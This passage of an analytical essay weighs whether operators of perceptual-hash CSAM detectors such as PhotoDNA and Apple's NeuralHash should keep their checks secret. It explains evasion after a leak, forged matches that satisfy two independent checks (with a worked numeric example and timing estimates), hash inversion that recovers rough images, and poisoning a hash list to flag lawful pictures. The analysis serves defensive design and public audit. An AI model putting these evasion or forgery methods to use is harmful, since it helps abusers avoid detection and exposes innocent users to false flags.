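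Apple's private set intersection protocol follows the principle. Apple published the whole method, and its privacy depends on keeping a few numbers secret. A hidden server model doesn't follow it, because the operator keeps the design secret and has no proof that the check would still work if the design were published. Prokos and colleagues describe the common view among researchers that "security by obscurity" is brittle and ineffective, and PhotoDNA's history since 2021 fits that view.

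Defenders of secret checks can reply that the model is a kind of key, because the operator can replace it if it leaks. Educated Guesswork made this point about Apple's second hash.

They can also point out that PhotoDNA's owners gave copies to companies and makers of forensic software, and that the leak came from one of those copies. By 2023 more than 150 organisations used it. If each holder of a secret has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it in any given year, a secret with 150 holders has an 81% chance of leaking over 11 years, compared with 1% for a secret with one holder. A model that never leaves one company's servers is therefore much safer than PhotoDNA was, although an employee or an intruder could still steal it.

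Even imperfect secrecy can be useful, because an attacker without the model has to rely on attacks that transfer from other models or on queries that the operator can count.

Kerckhoffs's principle is a poor guide to whether an operator should publish its detector. Nobody has yet built a perceptual hash that resists an attacker who knows how it works, and Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel call this a much harder open problem than resisting accidental collisions. Since no available detector satisfies the principle, keeping the detector secret protects better against attackers than publishing it. The principle is more useful for planning, because it implies that the operator should assume the model will leak.

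### What a key has that a model lacks

The claim that a model is just another key is weak. A cryptographer can calculate how hard a key is to guess. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible 128-bit keys, and a computer trying a billion billion per second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. A guess with one wrong bit is useless. Nobody can make such a calculation for a model, because a rough approximation of the model can be enough for an attacker, as the experiments with compressed models showed. An operator doesn't know how good an approximation an attacker can already build.

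A key is also easier to replace than a model. A computer can generate a new key in a fraction of a second, and it works as well as the old one. A new model has its own errors, so the operator has to repeat the testing. If it is trained on the same data, it will probably also share many of the old model's weaknesses.

Replacing a perceptual hash takes little computing. At 500 pictures a second, the speed set in the 2008 requirements, recomputing a list of 5 million hashes takes less than three hours. But only the organisations that hold the original pictures can recompute the list, and every service has to switch at the same time or keep both versions running. Five years after the leak, researchers could still use the leaked code to describe the version in service.

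Cryptographers design ciphers so that ordinary use doesn't weaken the key, and an attacker who sees enormous amounts of encrypted data learns nothing useful about it. With a detection model, an attacker learns a little about the decision boundary from every verdict, and a few hundred verdicts can be enough to find an input that the model misses.

An operator could build a real key into its check. NeuralHash, for example, multiplies a neural network's output by a fixed matrix, and a server could instead use a secret matrix that changes every month. But the key would protect only this last step, because the network would stay the same. If an attacker made a picture produce nearly the same network output as a listed picture, the two would match under almost any matrix.

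### Hashing in two places

Operators can also keep a hash function secret by running only part of it on the device. This is a form of what Prokos and colleagues call edge hashing, in which the phone computes all or part of the hash and sends the result to the server. The server finishes the calculation if needed and compares the hash with the list. The list never reaches the phone, but the server receives information about every picture, including harmless ones.

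It is awkward to choose which of PhotoDNA's steps should run on the phone and which on the server. If the phone only shrinks the picture and turns it grey, its code reveals almost nothing about the method, but the server receives a 26 by 26 pixel thumbnail of every picture the user sends. If the phone does all but the last step, the server receives less information, but anyone can read most of the algorithm from the phone's code. Microsoft offers a service that splits PhotoDNA between the two, but Prokos and colleagues don't say where it makes the split.

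Even a complete hash reveals something about the picture. In *Inverting PhotoDNA*, Athalye trained a neural network on pictures and their hashes and used it to recover thumbnail-quality images in which rough body shapes and faces are visible, although Microsoft says that nobody can recreate an image from a PhotoDNA hash. He chose many of the published examples for their quality, and the average result is worse. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) extends such attacks to PDQ and NeuralHash. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) treats the service provider as a possible attacker who reconstructs users' pictures from the hashes it collects. Edge hashing in an encrypted messenger would therefore weaken the encryption for everyone to keep the hashing method secret, and PhotoDNA's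 method is already public.

### If the server check leaks

The damage from a leak of the server's check depends on what the attacker wants. A leak doesn't help anyone evade a system where the server checks only the files flagged on the device, because the local check is the only obstacle. It is serious if the server checks everything, because the attacker can test altered copies on his own computer until one passes, then upload only that copy. Users of PhotoDNA have faced this risk since 2021.

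A leak helps an attacker most with forged matches, which have to fool both checks. Even independent checks give little protection after a leak. For example, suppose the attacker can change two properties of a picture, *a* and *b*, which both start at 0. The local check flags the picture if 3a + 4b is at least 10, and the server confirms the flag if 4a − 3b is at least 5.

As in the earlier example of transfer, the smallest change that satisfies the local formula, here a = 1.2 and b = 1.6, leaves the server's score at 0. An attacker who knows both formulas can solve them together to get a = 2 and b = 1, which gives scores of exactly 10 and 5. The size of the change, $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$, rises from 2 to 2.24, or 12%. In a real picture, an attacker can adjust thousands of pixels instead of two properties, which usually makes it easier to satisfy both checks. Independent checks protect against accidents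 and attackers who know only one check, but not against someone who knows both.

The system then has to rely on its other safeguards. A threshold makes the attacker produce more pictures, but this adds little work. If a system used PhotoDNA with a threshold like Apple's, making 31 forgeries would take about five days on one computer with the 2023 method, and under three hours with the 2026 method, at five minutes each.

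Human reviewers can still reject a harmless picture, and they do so more reliably when the service holds the full picture instead of a small copy like Apple's.

Access limits are still useful because they keep the hash list away from forgers. A leak would also harm the people in the pictures, since an attacker could invert the hashes to recover rough images of them.

An operator that discovers the leak can replace the check. But a thief has no reason to announce the theft, and the operator may see only that recall is falling, if it can measure recall at all. Replacing the model on a fixed schedule limits how long a stolen copy stays useful, but each replacement needs all the testing of a new model.

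### What the public can't check

Secrecy prevents the public from finding out whether a check is accurate and whether it looks only for what the operator says. Apple tried to reduce this problem in 2021 by letting outsiders inspect the phone's part of its design. Researchers could read the code on the device, and Apple promised to publish a root hash, a fingerprint of the encrypted list, for each version of its operating system. Users could compare this hash with the one shown in their phone's settings. Auditors could visit Apple and confirm that every entry came from at least two child safety organisations, without those organisations having to reveal their hashes.

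Educated Guesswork doubts that this offers much assurance. The phone itself computes the fingerprint shown in its settings, so a compromised phone could show the right fingerprint while using a different list. The blog also questions why the audit had to take place on Apple's premises, when a zero-knowledge proof, which proves a claim without revealing the data behind it, might let anyone check.

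Apple's mathematics would allow a public check of this kind. In the earlier example with small numbers, Apple's secret is 7, and a listed picture with the hash 20 appears in the table as 140. Suppose a newspaper suspects that the list contains a political cartoon whose hash is 33. Apple could publish 7 × 33 = 231, with a proof that it used the same secret as in the rest of the system. Anyone could then see that 231 isn't in the table. In the real protocol, such a proof would not reveal the secret.

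Apple couldn't do this for every picture, however, because anyone could then submit hashes and learn which are listed, and a forger needs that information. Apple would have to limit the service to well-known lawful pictures. Even then, an answer about one version of the cartoon wouldn't show whether a cropped copy with a different hash is listed.

The check would still catch an attack that approval by two organisations can't. Prokos and colleagues describe an attacker who alters an illegal picture until its hash matches that of a lawful one, then gets it onto the list. Child safety organisations would approve the altered picture in good faith because it is illegal, and the system would then flag everyone who sends the lawful one. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (2022) extends the idea to photos of a particular place, so that the system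 reports people who take pictures there. If the lawful picture were a famous cartoon, a proof about it would expose the first attack, but nobody would think to request a proof about a photo that hasn't been taken yet.

Reviewers would recognise these matches as false, which is a reasonable answer for a service that can already see its users' photos. Prokos and colleagues argue that this answer fails for encrypted messages, because users were promised that nobody else could read them, and a reviewer who looks at a harmless picture breaks that promise. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel would object to scanning on the device even if the hash functions were accurate, because governments could extend it beyond CSAM.

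Apple's promised audits did not cover its second hash or its reviewers, because Apple offered only the code on the device for inspection. Apple could have kept the second hash secret and still let an independent tester measure its error rate. It could then have published the result with a fingerprint of the function, so that auditors could later confirm that Apple was still using the function the tester had examined. An attacker would learn almost nothing from the error rate or the fingerprint. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel want operators to publish both the design and the testing procedures of perceptual hashes. For a hash that has to stay on a server, I think only the demand for testing procedures is clearly right. PhotoDNA's owners could have met that demand at any time since 2009 without releasing any code.
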